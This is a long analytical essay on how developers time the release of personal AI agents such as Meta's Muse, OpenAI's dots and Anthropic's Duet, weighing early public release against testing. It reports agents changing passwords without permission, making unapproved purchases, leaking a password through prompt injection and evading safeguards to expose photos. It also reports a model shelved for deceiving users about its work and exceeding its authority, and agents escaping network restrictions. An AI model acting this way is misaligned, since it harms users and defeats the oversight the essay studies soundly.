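When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious (from 100% to 59%) and a slightly pessimistic one bolder (from 0% to 46%). In both cases, a partial release gives the planner some information without committing everyone. So for a personal agent, the answer depends on which effects the developer can reverse. The reversible column applies to a faulty booking feature on a hosted agent, and the irreversible column applies to leaked mail or published code.

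Gans's model probably exaggerates how many users a developer needs to discover a harm, because it assumes that half the possible users provide half the chance of discovering it. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 tasks, which is a tiny fraction of a day's use of Muse. The developer would learn almost nothing more about that fault by releasing the agent to millions more people. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so his work should not be read as a general argument for releasing everything to everyone.

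Gans argues that a laboratory can find the direct effects of AI but not those that arise as people adjust to it. His assumption fits better when a harm depends on many people using the product together. For example, one agent checking for a restaurant table does no harm. A trial with 1,000 users spread across a country might never put two of them in competition for the same table. A developer could learn more by giving agents to most of the diners in a single town.

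Better safeguards also weaken the case for early release, because finding a fault early is less useful if adoption is reversible and the safeguards reduce the damage. A developer that cites both its excellent safeguards and its urgent need to learn therefore weakens one of the two arguments.

### Faults that led to repairs, and faults that stayed

Muse is a good test of these claims because users and outsiders have reported many faults since its launch. Several employees received messages that seemed to belong to somebody else, including the one with two bank balances. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team attributed these messages to built-in prompts that pushed Muse to contact users between sessions. Muse appeared to respond by inventing messages, often about money or security.

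A tester who gives an agent a task and checks the result would probably miss this fault, because the messages came when nobody had asked for anything. Everyday use evidently helped reveal it, but these reports came from Meta's employees, so a longer staff trial might have found it before the launch. Meta says its employees use different versions from the public, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026), so their reports are an imperfect guide to the public product.

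Finding the fault did not immediately lead to a lasting fix either. In late September, a member of the same team said a similar problem reported by a user was a temporary glitch that Meta had resolved that day, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. But the employee received the bank balances in November. Meta has since said it has dealt with the problem.

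Meta was much quicker to repair the flaw that Patrick Wardle found in the Mac app. Within a day it removed the hidden setting that had let malicious software redirect the user's dictation to another server, as Columbus reports. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor* reports that Wardle also criticised Meta for processing dictation on its own servers when recent Macs can do it themselves. The release clearly led to this repair, but Wardle needed only a copy of the app to find the flaw, and Meta could have sent him one before millions of people installed Muse.

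Public complaints can also persuade other companies to act. After a columnist accused Muse of reading his messages, Apple tightened permissions in a test version of macOS on 16 November. But IBTimes UK notes that permissions already granted would stay in force, so people who had installed Muse early did not automatically get the full benefit.

Meta responds to such complaints by saying that users had granted the permissions. User reports lead to a fix only if the company accepts that they describe a problem.

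Prompt injection has persisted much longer. More than a year after Altman's warning, when several companies' agents were in public use, Meta still described it as unsolved. Developers have used reported attacks to block particular tricks and to limit what a deceived agent can do, but they have not learned from public use how to make a model reliably ignore hostile instructions. Releasing an agent to more people is unlikely to solve a problem that researchers already understand well and can study in a laboratory.

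Companies also launch products with faults that testing has already revealed. In the week of Muse's launch, employees were still reporting serious security flaws, including one that exposed a user's private photos, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Meta might still defend the launch by citing the agent's benefits, but it can't say it had to release Muse to find those flaws.

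### Who bears the risk?

Critics object that iterative deployment makes the public part of an experiment. The Decoder accepts that Altman may be right about the need for real-world learning, but expects that there will almost certainly be victims when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The losses so far include a non-refundable Airbnb booking that a Meta employee had not authorised. Infobae reports that another employee said Muse had accidentally enrolled him in dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. According to The Straits Times, Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so users can end up paying for the mistakes Meta learns from.

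Defenders can reply that users choose to take part and that both OpenAI and Meta warn them about mistakes. This is reasonable for someone who joins a research preview after reading a clear description of the risks. It is weaker for someone who installs a free app because an Instagram advert promised help with shopping, and it does not apply to a friend whose emails the agent reads. Refunding losses during the preview could make the arrangement fairer and would also give the developer a financial reason to keep the preview small.

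Slow harms can go unnoticed after release because nobody reports them. A user who has gradually lost the ability to deal with her landlord may still be satisfied with her agent, and one whose agent never showed her a cheaper hotel does not know she missed it. Defenders of early release can answer that short laboratory tests would not reveal these harms either, so people have to use the product for years. But that use will reveal the harms only if researchers measure its effects.

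A waitlist could let researchers measure an agent's effects on its users cheaply. If a company chose at random whom to admit first, researchers could compare those people with others still waiting, and see whether the agent saved time, changed what people bought or made them less confident. The comparison would end once everyone had access, so it would work better for effects that appear within months than for dependence that builds up over years. A company that releases its agent to everyone on the same day loses the chance to make this comparison.

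Critics also doubt that a company will withdraw a popular product when it discovers a serious fault. In Gans's model, the planner stops adoption as soon as it discovers that the damage exceeds the benefit, but a company that expects billions of dollars from an agent has a strong reason to dispute the evidence or try another repair. Microsoft did remove Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after trolls taught it to produce offensive posts, and Anthropic did suspend two of its models for almost three weeks in June 2026. But Microsoft had far less to lose from removing an experimental chatbot than Meta would have from withdrawing Muse.

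If a company would never withdraw its agent, adoption is irreversible in practice, even though the agent runs on the company's computers. In the table based on Gans's equations, irreversibility lowers the best initial share from 100% to 59% when the chance of harm is 30%. A company could make its promise to withdraw more credible by publishing a limit in advance. For example, it could commit to suspending payments if independent auditors confirm more than five unauthorised purchases per million.

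### Can bounties and outside tests replace early release?

A bug bounty can attract skilled attackers before a product has enough users to interest criminals. In the invented example, an attack that cost $20,000 to develop was not worthwhile until an agent had 400,000 users. A reward of $90,000, which Meta has paid for a single flaw in Muse, would make the same work profitable even if the agent had no users. Researchers can also report a flaw privately, so the company can fix it before anyone loses money.

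A company doesn't need a public launch to find faults that its testing missed. It could give a few hundred researchers working copies of the agent and test accounts full of invented emails. Serious flaws can come to light before the public has access. Just before launch, Meta fixed a weakness that could have let the Muse agent out of its virtual machine and given a user access to sensitive internal databases at Meta, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*.

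Researchers look for faults that earn a reward, so a bounty for getting an agent to reveal passwords will not produce many reports of agents cancelling meetings or buying insurance that the user didn't want. A criminal who finds a flaw may also keep it secret if it is worth more than the bounty. A lack of new reports therefore doesn't prove that no serious flaws remain.

Outside testing can find a wider range of faults if the testers differ from the product's developers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release. It acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would exclude them next time. For a personal agent, the board could include deaf users,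 café owners and people with 20 years of email, as well as restaurants and others who would have to deal with the agent without using it.

The tests of Muse with Signal show that a small outside group can find a lot. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute needed only an Android phone, a Mac and an iPhone to establish which devices let Muse read the messages. But they knew what to look for because an employee had already received the strange reminder about her sister. Outside testers would have been less likely to run these tests without her report, which came from one person's ordinary use and did not require a release to millions.

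## Why did Meta delay Muse and then release it?

Employees testing Muse reported serious failures before its release. Meta postponed the launch in April 2026 to work on security, then released Muse on 8 September. Meta says Muse had become safe enough by then. People who know about an August meeting say Mark Zuckerberg feared falling behind the startup Instinct.

### From memo to launch

The New York Times gave the fullest account in October 2026, in an article that The Indian Express republished. It traces Muse to July 2025, when Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence". He had recently reorganised Meta's AI division around the idea and hired Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman to lead it, with Wang in charge of developing models and Friedman in charge of products. Vishal Shah, the vice president of AI products, recalled that they imagined something like Muse but could not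 say exactly what the product would be.

They found an answer in OpenClaw that November. "It all kind of clicked," Shah said. Friedman ordered 200 Mac Minis, small computers that can run OpenClaw, and stacked them outside his office for employees to take. Meta then began building a similar agent for people who aren't software engineers.

Meta's leaders had also seen early on how such an agent could overstep. Friedman was asking his OpenClaw agent about ways to sleep better when it took over his self-driving Tesla and redirected him to a grocery store to buy magnesium pills. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent deleted her email. Friedman demonstrated Muse to Meta's board the same month.

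Muse originally ran on Anthropic's models. In April, Meta introduced its own model, Muse Spark, which could replace them. Shah said Meta had a version of Muse it could have released by then. He told Reuters reporter Katie Paul that the company put off the release in April to make the product more secure. The delay lasted about five months.

Instinct, which had only 14 employees, grew more popular in August. Zuckerberg called Wang and Friedman to a meeting about it. Three people with knowledge of the meeting told the New York Times that he said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

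### What staff testing had shown

The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent* reported most of the known failures shortly before the launch, when Muse was still called Hatch. The details below are from two summaries of that article, Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* and Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026). The last two rows come from internal posts that Reuters saw.

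| What the agent did | When it happened or an employee reported it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account without permission | Reported in August | Kumari, 8 September |
| Sent an email that it had been told to clear first | During testing | Shopifreaks, 6 September |
| Moved a tester's travel points into a hotel account instead of booking a hotel | During testing | Shopifreaks, 6 September |
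| Directed an employee to place an order on a scam website | During testing | Kumari, 8 September |
| Revealed a password to someone who emailed the account it could read | During testing | Shopifreaks, 6 September |
| Got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos | Reported in launch week | Paul, 8 September |
| Stopped watching for tickets without telling the user | Reported in launch week | Paul, 8 September |

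The New York Times separately reported a password change, citing two of its three sources. It also reported that Muse had led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. The accounts do not include how much money anyone lost.

The failures differ greatly in seriousness. In the last one, an employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors and sometimes turned the monitoring off "for no apparent reason". Someone might miss out on a concert ticket as a result, but this was not a fault in Sentinel, the monitor that checks Muse's actions.

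The revealed password is much more worrying, because an attacker could cause that failure deliberately. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal and was also testing the agent, obtained the password just by sending an email. The exposed photos are worrying because the employee had made a harmless request that an ordinary parent might make, asking only which toys were visible in pictures from a child's birthday party.

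Meta responded to some of these failures before launch. According to Kumari, it added a "hard gate" that made the agent stop and ask before certain sensitive actions, a protected store for password-reset links and login codes, and checks for fraudulent websites. A person familiar with the work told The Information that all the failures it had described happened before Meta added the current safety layer.

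If that is right, those failures are poor evidence of how the released version behaved. But it also means the safety layer was new. If the employee reported the password change soon after it happened, Meta had less than six weeks to test the gate before the launch. The iCloud failure is harder to dismiss as an old problem, because the employee described it in the week of the launch. Meta did not respond when Reuters asked about it, but has since said that employees use different versions from the public, so the fault may not have been in the public version.

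Muse could also be very useful in testing. One employee called it "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had helped so much with the arrangements. Meta had evidence of both real benefits and serious faults, but people outside the company can't tell from internal posts like these how common either was, because they don't know how many tasks the testers gave Muse.

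### Two explanations for the release

Meta and the New York Times agree that the company delayed Muse for safety reasons, but they disagree about why the delay ended. Shah described the delay on launch day and Zuckerberg mentioned it a week later, so Meta did not invent it in response to the newspaper's article.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta postponed Muse in April for security work | Shah and Zuckerberg, speaking publicly | Confirms it |
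| Employees were still reporting serious flaws in launch week | Internal posts seen by Reuters | Did not comment on the specific posts |
| Zuckerberg said in August that Muse was ready despite the risks | Three unnamed people | No reported denial of the meeting or the remark |
| Wang and Friedman knew about the password change | Two of those people | No reported denial |
| Zuckerberg acted because he feared losing ground to Instinct | The unnamed people | Disputes it |
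| Muse had reached Meta's minimum standard | Shah, speaking publicly | Its own claim |

The three unnamed sources had a reason to stay anonymous, since they were not authorised to discuss confidential matters, and three people who agree are better evidence than one. But people with "knowledge of the meeting" did not necessarily attend it, and all three could have heard about it from the same person. They are also better placed to report what Zuckerberg said than why he made the decision.

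Meta's denial doesn't explain why it released Muse in September. Its spokesman said the company was proud of the work and had delayed Muse for several months "to make sure we got this right", which explains only why it didn't come out in April. Meta also has an interest in presenting the launch as a safety decision, especially since Zuckerberg cited the delay as proof that companies can regulate themselves.

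Both explanations could be true. Suppose that Muse passed Meta's minimum standard in early August, and that Meta would normally have spent another two months improving it. Instinct's growth could then have persuaded Zuckerberg to release it immediately. Shah would be right that Muse had passed, even if competition determined the date, as the unnamed sources said. Muse could also have met a minimum standard and still been "ready despite the risks", since Shah himself said that nobody could rule out mistakes.

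The accounts would conflict if Muse had not yet passed when Zuckerberg ordered the release, or if Meta lowered the standard to meet his date. Dated records could show whether either happened. For example, a launch schedule from July that already named early September would suggest that Instinct made little difference. Instinct would seem to have made a large difference if the records showed that Meta cut its test plan short after the meeting.

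The limited evidence about Meta's planning does not settle this. In late August, The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* cited internal documents in which Meta planned a launch as soon as the next several weeks. Meta was already close to launching if it wrote them before the meeting, but if it wrote them afterwards, they may just reflect Zuckerberg's decision.

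### What was the threshold?

Shah told Reuters that the extra work had allowed Meta to "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar" for releasing Muse. Another version of the Reuters story, NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, says the minimum requirements covered safety, security, privacy, model performance and other metrics, but neither version gives a number for any of them. Meta's launch post lists Muse's protections, such as Sentinel and the separate virtual machines, but no criteria for release.

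A list of protections, such as Muse asking before it makes a purchase, doesn't show how often the agent bought something without asking during the tests, or how often would have been too often. A threshold that Muse could fail might have been "no unapproved purchase in 100,000 attempts" or "no password revealed to a team of skilled attackers in four weeks". Outsiders could then have asked whether the threshold was strict enough and whether Muse had met it.

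Whether Muse passed could also depend on how Meta combined its metrics. Suppose Meta scored it out of 10 on five measures and required an average of 7. An agent with 3 for privacy and 8 for everything else would pass, because (3 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8) ÷ 5 = 7. It would fail if Meta instead required at least 6 on each measure. Both rules could be called a minimum bar, but only the second would prevent high scores on other measures from making up for poor privacy. Shah did not say which kind of rule Meta used.

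Meta judged for itself whether Muse had passed. Shah's remarks do not mention an outside body that could have refused permission. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's AI laboratory already works with independent experts in various fields, according to ETV Bharat, but he did not say that any of them had approved Muse for release. Outside advice is useful even without a veto, but it gives the public less assurance if the company can overrule it privately.

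It is also unclear what would have counted as failing. The report about iCloud photos did not stop the launch. Meta may have fixed the flaw in time, found it did not affect the public version, or decided it was rare enough to accept. Each could be a reasonable ground for going ahead, but they imply very different standards. The last would mean Meta was willing to release an agent it knew could expose private photos.

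Meta could have published the standard and kept the details of its attacks secret. Publishing a limit of one unapproved payment per million, for example, would not help criminals steal money. It would give critics a specific limit to hold the company to, which may be one reason companies prefer phrases like "minimum bar".

### What Meta limited, and what it left open

Meta placed some limits on the release. Muse was available only to people aged 18 or over and, for the time being, only in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It also came with approval requests and adjustable permissions.

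Even with these limits, a very large number of people could use Muse. Meta advertised it as an agent that required no technical experience. People without technical experience have the most to gain from an agent that needs no setup, but they are also less likely than OpenClaw's early users to notice when it behaves strangely. Meta could have kept the same approval rules and started with 10,000 invited adults, which would have given it evidence from outside the company before most people had access.

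Meta also released Muse before finishing one of the protections it had planned. Axios reported that Meta hoped to release the Confidential VM, which would hide users' data from Meta, by the end of the year. This does not prove that the launch was premature, since a company that waits for every planned improvement will never release anything. But people who wanted that protection had to wait or use Muse without it.

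Meta soon expanded Muse to more countries, including Canada by October and Britain by late November. Zuckerberg said computing capacity was the main constraint on this expansion, so safety testing was probably not the only reason Meta expanded country by country.

By the time of the British launch, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) had reported employees' complaints about unrequested messages, including some about childcare and product orders that were not theirs. Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour since Muse's launch. Meta called the examples it was shown "isolated incidents" and evidently did not consider them a reason to stop expanding.

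### Can the results vindicate the decision?

The New York Times wrote in October that the decision had been successful so far, citing 6.6 million downloads and only a few safety "hiccups". This is a reasonable judgement about Meta's business, but whether the company was right to accept the risk depends on what it knew on 8 September, including how likely a serious failure was and what another month of testing might have found.

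Taking a bad risk often turns out well. Suppose Muse had a 10% chance of causing a disaster in its first three months, such as leaking thousands of people's mailboxes. Nine times out of ten there would be no disaster, and the decision to release it would look sound even if a 10% chance was far too high.

Three months without a disaster would also reveal surprisingly little about which risk Meta had taken. If someone initially thinks that a 10% chance and a 1% chance are equally plausible, the probability that the true figure was 10% falls only to

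0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 48%.

If the alternative to a 1% chance of disaster was a 90% chance, the same three months without a disaster would lower the probability of that alternative from 50% to about 9%. A quiet start is therefore good evidence that Meta was not extremely reckless, but very weak evidence that it chose an acceptable risk instead of one ten times as high.

The number of reported harms may also be too low. The bank balances that one employee received, for example, could still turn out to be a harmless invention or a serious leak. A user whose data has leaked may not find out for years. Honest researchers, such as Patrick Wardle, also made some dangers public, which a criminal would have had no reason to do.

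The harms so far also do not prove that Meta should have waited. Almost any release to millions of people will produce some mistakes, and Matt Robb's trouble with his home address could have happened even if the decision to release Muse was reasonable. Critics would need to show that Meta had good reason to expect such failures to be too common or too severe, or that a short delay would have prevented them without sacrificing much.

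The reports from launch week give critics some support, because testers were still finding serious flaws. Defenders can reply that testers always find flaws in complicated software, so this alone isn't a reason to wait. It would be more informative to know whether testers were finding fewer serious flaws over time. If employees did the same amount of testing each week and the weekly number of new serious flaws fell from, say, 20 in June to one in early September, another month of testing would probably have found few more. If the number was still 20, Meta had a strong reason to keep Muse inside the company.

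## How have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and others timed their releases?

When Meta finally launched Muse, it gave access to every adult in the United States at once. Most other developers of personal agents started with a smaller group, usually paying subscribers, and widened access over weeks or months. Some said they first needed to improve safety or quality, one said it was short of computers, and some gave no public reason.

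### OpenAI: paying users first

In January 2025, OpenAI released its first consumer agent, Operator, as a research preview for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which then cost $200 a month. Operator worked through a web browser. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and soon reached subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. OpenAI trained both products to refuse some high-stakes tasks, such as bank transfers. It also launched ChatGPT agent without ChatGPT's memory feature, because an attacker might have used prompt injection to extract stored information about the user.

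OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. They have a memory and keep working after the user closes the conversation. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI offered them only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers in "eligible markets", and Pro plans started at $100 a month. Plus subscribers, who had been able to use ChatGPT agent the year before, did not get access at launch.

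OpenAI presented Dots as a first stage. Sam Altman told reporters at the launch event to "expect us to do a mass-market [product] for billions of people someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which cites the technology newsletter Platformer.

A small first audience limits the harm from a fault, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to start with its most expensive plans. An always-on agent uses computing power even when its user asks for nothing, so giving it away is expensive. Dots also suited professionals better than most consumers. OpenAI's demonstration showed them updating calendars and reviewing customer feedback in workplace chat channels. The investment analyst Adam Crisafulli told clients that this focus on work was probably a relief for Meta. Casey Newton of Platformer estimated that his dot did about two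 hours of work for 15 minutes of his own effort, including answering a bookkeeper's questions and helping with an insurance broker's form. That could easily be worth $100 a month to a business owner, but perhaps not to someone who mainly wants restaurant bookings.

On 19 November, OpenAI began testing dots with a small number of Plus subscribers and opened them to everyone on its Business Standard plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT, wrote that he was hearing better feedback about the agents' proactivity after many improvements and looked forward to more. On 2 December, 64 days after the launch, OpenAI began admitting all Plus subscribers and, for the first time, people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

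OpenAI gave its dots agents more freedom on the same day it extended them to ChatGPT Plus users. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reports that dots now asked less often about actions the user had already allowed, though they still asked before important ones. With the user's approval, they could also log in to websites with saved passwords. If complaints per user doubled in December, OpenAI would have to work out whether the new users or the new freedoms were responsible. A company that changes only one of these at a time learns more from each stage, but its product improves more slowly.

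The December update also gave users a screen that shows what their dot is doing and lets them stop a task. Bonifacic found that they still could not delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot. When he asked when free accounts might get access, OpenAI gave no specifics. Computing capacity may have become less of a constraint by then, since OpenAI temporarily raised the usage limits for dots while admitting many more people.

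### Shelving a model and delaying a product

The day before it launched dots, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for reporting its work.

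The new model was, however, less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to make an agent persist through obstacles without exceeding its permitted scope. For example, when a website rejects a model's first login attempt, it is annoying if the model gives up, but it may be dangerous if the model looks for another way in.

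Suppose the old model completes 70 out of 100 tasks and oversteps its permission in one, while the new model completes 80 and oversteps in three. The new model completes ten more tasks but oversteps in two more, so it is better only if an overstep does less than five times as much harm as a completed task does good. That might be true of searching for recipes, but it is very unlikely to be true of managing a bank account. OpenAI has not published the equivalent figures for GPT-6.1 Astra.

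Without them, it is hard to say how bad the model was. Altman said it was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals we look at" and advised against reading too much into the decision, according to CBS News. Newsroom America says the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Both descriptions could fit the same test results, because a model whose rate of deception rose only slightly may still deceive people often.

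Shelving a model is different from delaying a product, because a company can use one model in several products or replace the model in a product that people already use. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, ChatGPT and Codex customers did not get the upgrade they expected, but dots launched on time with the older GPT-6 Astra. Meta's delay of Muse meant that nobody outside the company could use the agent.

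Shelving a model therefore usually hurts the company less than postponing a product, provided it has an older model that works well. OpenAI's decision shows that a poor safety result can stop an upgrade, but not that OpenAI would postpone a whole product it wanted to launch at its annual conference. Keeping the older model also doesn't fix faults elsewhere in the product, such as an approval request that users don't understand.

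Withholding a model also protects only the people who would have used it. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which meant continuing to run it internally. Testing a model that oversteps its permission can endanger people outside the company, as OpenAI's test agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had dealt with the risk inside the laboratory separately, by pausing training, testing and other uses of tools by its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions.

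OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra in stages earlier that month. It went first to a limited set of organisations and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model had been in public use for only a few weeks when dots launched.

OpenAI published some evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safer than earlier models. In an internal test of difficult business tasks, such as ones where an agent might delete data or share a dashboard too widely, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how often Astra still produced them. Its rate would be 2.2% if Sol's was 20%, but 0.22% if Sol's was 2%.

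OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of tests, compared with 48% for its predecessor without safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The difference is impressive, but the meaning of 0% depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 clean tests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. These results are also for a model, whereas a dot adds memory, connected accounts and work that it starts by itself, any of which can introduce faults that a test of the model would miss.

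### Anthropic: a late and narrow preview

Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October, six weeks after Muse and three weeks after dots. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* called the company "late to the party". Anthropic admitted only American Pro and Max subscribers from a waitlist, and ran the agent on Claude Opus 5.5, a model its customers could already use.

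Anthropic limited what Duet can do as well as who can have it. Anthropic bans Duet from trading securities or moving money between accounts, even if the user approves. It says Duet is designed to get the user's approval before sending messages, making payments, signing or deleting anything. A separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) should stop Duet from sharing credit card or government identity numbers, though unlike the ban on trading, the classifier can make mistakes. Duet may share health or financial details only when the user explicitly tells it to.

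According to The Indian Express, Anthropic tested Duet's defences by attacking them itself and hired an outside firm for a penetration test, in which security experts try to break in. It did not give the results when it announced Duet, so early applicants had to trust that the tests had gone well, though it said it would share more about safety in the following days. It was more open about ordinary faults, such as misreading a conversation or misjudging what was urgent. Users also could not watch Duet's browser, whereas a dot's user can open the dot's computer and check its progress.

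Anthropic's stated reason for previewing Duet was mostly about quality. It wanted testers' reports to help it decide when Duet should message people, since too many messages would annoy users and could add to approval fatigue. Anthropic said it was adding testers gradually.

On 15 October, six days before the announcement, the Chinese business site Huxiu suggested other reasons why Anthropic had no personal agent. Its article *为什么Anthropic不做Personal AI* (2026) says about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and from developers who build on its models. Anthropic also had no consumer service as popular as ChatGPT or WhatsApp through which to offer an agent.

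Huxiu also cites an estimate that OpenClaw, which checks for work every 30 minutes by default, can take in 4.8 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day. At the list price of Opus 5.5, that would cost about $19 a day, or $570 a month, for a single user. At the same rate of about 40 cents per check, an agent that checked every four hours would cost about $2.40 a day, or roughly $71 a month, still more than the $20 that a Pro subscriber pays. Anthropic's own costs are presumably well below its list price, but the estimate still helps explain why Duet checks accounts only every few hours. Anthropic itself says that constant checking would use up subscribers' limits much faster.

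Huxiu thought safety probably mattered too. Claude Tag, an agent for workplace chat that Anthropic released in June, records its actions and lets an administrator decide which tools and data it can reach in each channel. A household has no such administrator. Huxiu also suggested that Anthropic might be wary of users becoming emotionally dependent on a friendly, always-available agent, but said the company had never given this as a reason.

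All of this is inference, and none of these reasons was enough to keep Anthropic out of the market, since it announced Duet six days later. Some of them do fit the product, which is for professionals and comes only with paid plans. The argument about administrators fits less well. If Anthropic had thought agents were safest in organisations with their own controls, it might have offered Duet to business customers first, but its Team and Enterprise customers could not use the preview.

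The late launch does not prove that Anthropic started late or spent longer on safety. According to Huxiu, the company accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March, including an unreleased agent environment called Conway that could start running in response to scheduled tasks or outside events. If Conway was an early form of Duet, which Anthropic has not confirmed, Anthropic had begun work on Duet more than six months before announcing it.

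### Google: from the most expensive plan to a free one

Google took its agent, Gemini Spark, from a small paying audience to a free worldwide one in a little over six months. It launched Spark in May 2026 for American subscribers to AI Ultra, its top plan, according to Android Authority's *Google’s Gemini Spark is ready to run your digital errands* (2026). The Week was therefore out of date when it described Spark as in testing in late November. From the start, Spark could work in the user's Gmail, calendar and documents, and on websites where the user was logged in.

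In July, Google opened its Gemini Spark agent to subscribers of the cheaper AI Pro plan in the United States and to Ultra subscribers in some other countries (Moon, *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*, 2026). In November, it renamed the agent Tasks and made it free in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. In early December, it extended free access to 190 countries and territories, which it said made the agent available to hundreds of millions more people (Infobae, *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks*, 2026).

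Google restricts the free version to users who are 18 or over, have a personal Google account rather than one from an employer or school, and keep their Gemini history switched on. Paying subscribers get higher usage limits. Some features, including phone calls to businesses and purchases through Google Pay, were available only in the United States in November, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, which relays The Verge. Google said the agent would ask permission before sensitive actions such as purchases, and that it ran on a virtual machine that no other user could reach.

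Google's staged release of Spark may reflect caution, a wish to sell more Ultra subscriptions, or a shortage of computers to serve everyone. The expensive plan kept the first group small, and Google limited calls and payments to one country while it expanded the rest. Free access came with a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If that model is cheaper to run, which is a guess, cost may explain the date better than any safety result. Google does not appear to have published a test that Spark had to pass before each expansion.

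Google also gave no reason for blocking Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*. It left out the same places in December, along with Nigeria. European regulation may explain the European exclusions, but it did not make offering an agent there impossible, since OpenAI opened dots to the same European countries that week.

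### Apple and Microsoft: announced before they were ready

Apple presented a more personal Siri in June 2024. It was supposed to understand a user's messages, calendar and screen and to act inside other apps, and Apple advertised it to sell the iPhone 16. In March 2025, the company said these features would take longer than it had thought. Three months later, Craig Federighi, its head of software, said the first version had not met customers' expectations for quality and that Apple had needed to rebuild it on a new design.

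In March 2025, Simon Willison suspected that prompt injection had also contributed to the delay, because the new Siri would read private information and then act on it. Apple did not say so, and this is an informed outsider's guess. However, quality and safety overlap in an assistant like this, since sending a message to the wrong person is both a failure at the task and a breach of privacy.

Hindustan Times dates the redesigned Siri to June 2026, two years after Apple first showed the idea. Apple holds its developer conference in June, so this may be when Apple announced the redesign rather than when most people received it. Apple now calls Siri "a profoundly more capable and personal assistant", according to The Indian Express, though it can do less on its own than agents like Muse. Apple's delay is therefore better evidence of how hard a reliable assistant is to build than of how long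 a finished one should stay in testing.

Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots so that the user can later search for something she saw. It is not an agent, because it does not carry out tasks, but it raised a similar question about private data. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to switch it on by default on a new range of computers that went on sale on 18 June.

Security researchers got Recall running before those computers went on sale and found that it stored the text from its screenshots in a database that malicious software on the computer could easily read. Microsoft first responded by making Recall optional, adding encryption and requiring users to confirm their identity. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it postponed the feature so that volunteers in its Windows testing programme could try it first.

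They did not receive it until November, after Microsoft had redesigned how Recall protected its data and hired an outside firm to test it. The general release followed in April 2025. Recall is the clearest case here of a delay that produced specific improvements, because users in April 2025 had protections that buyers in June 2024 would not have had under the original plan. It also shows that outsiders can find a serious design flaw before a mass release if they have access to the software.

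Microsoft used the delay mainly to protect the computer's owner. Recall could still store messages from people who had never agreed to it, and in May 2025 Signal changed its Windows app to keep conversations out of Recall's screenshots.

### Instinct: growth by invitation

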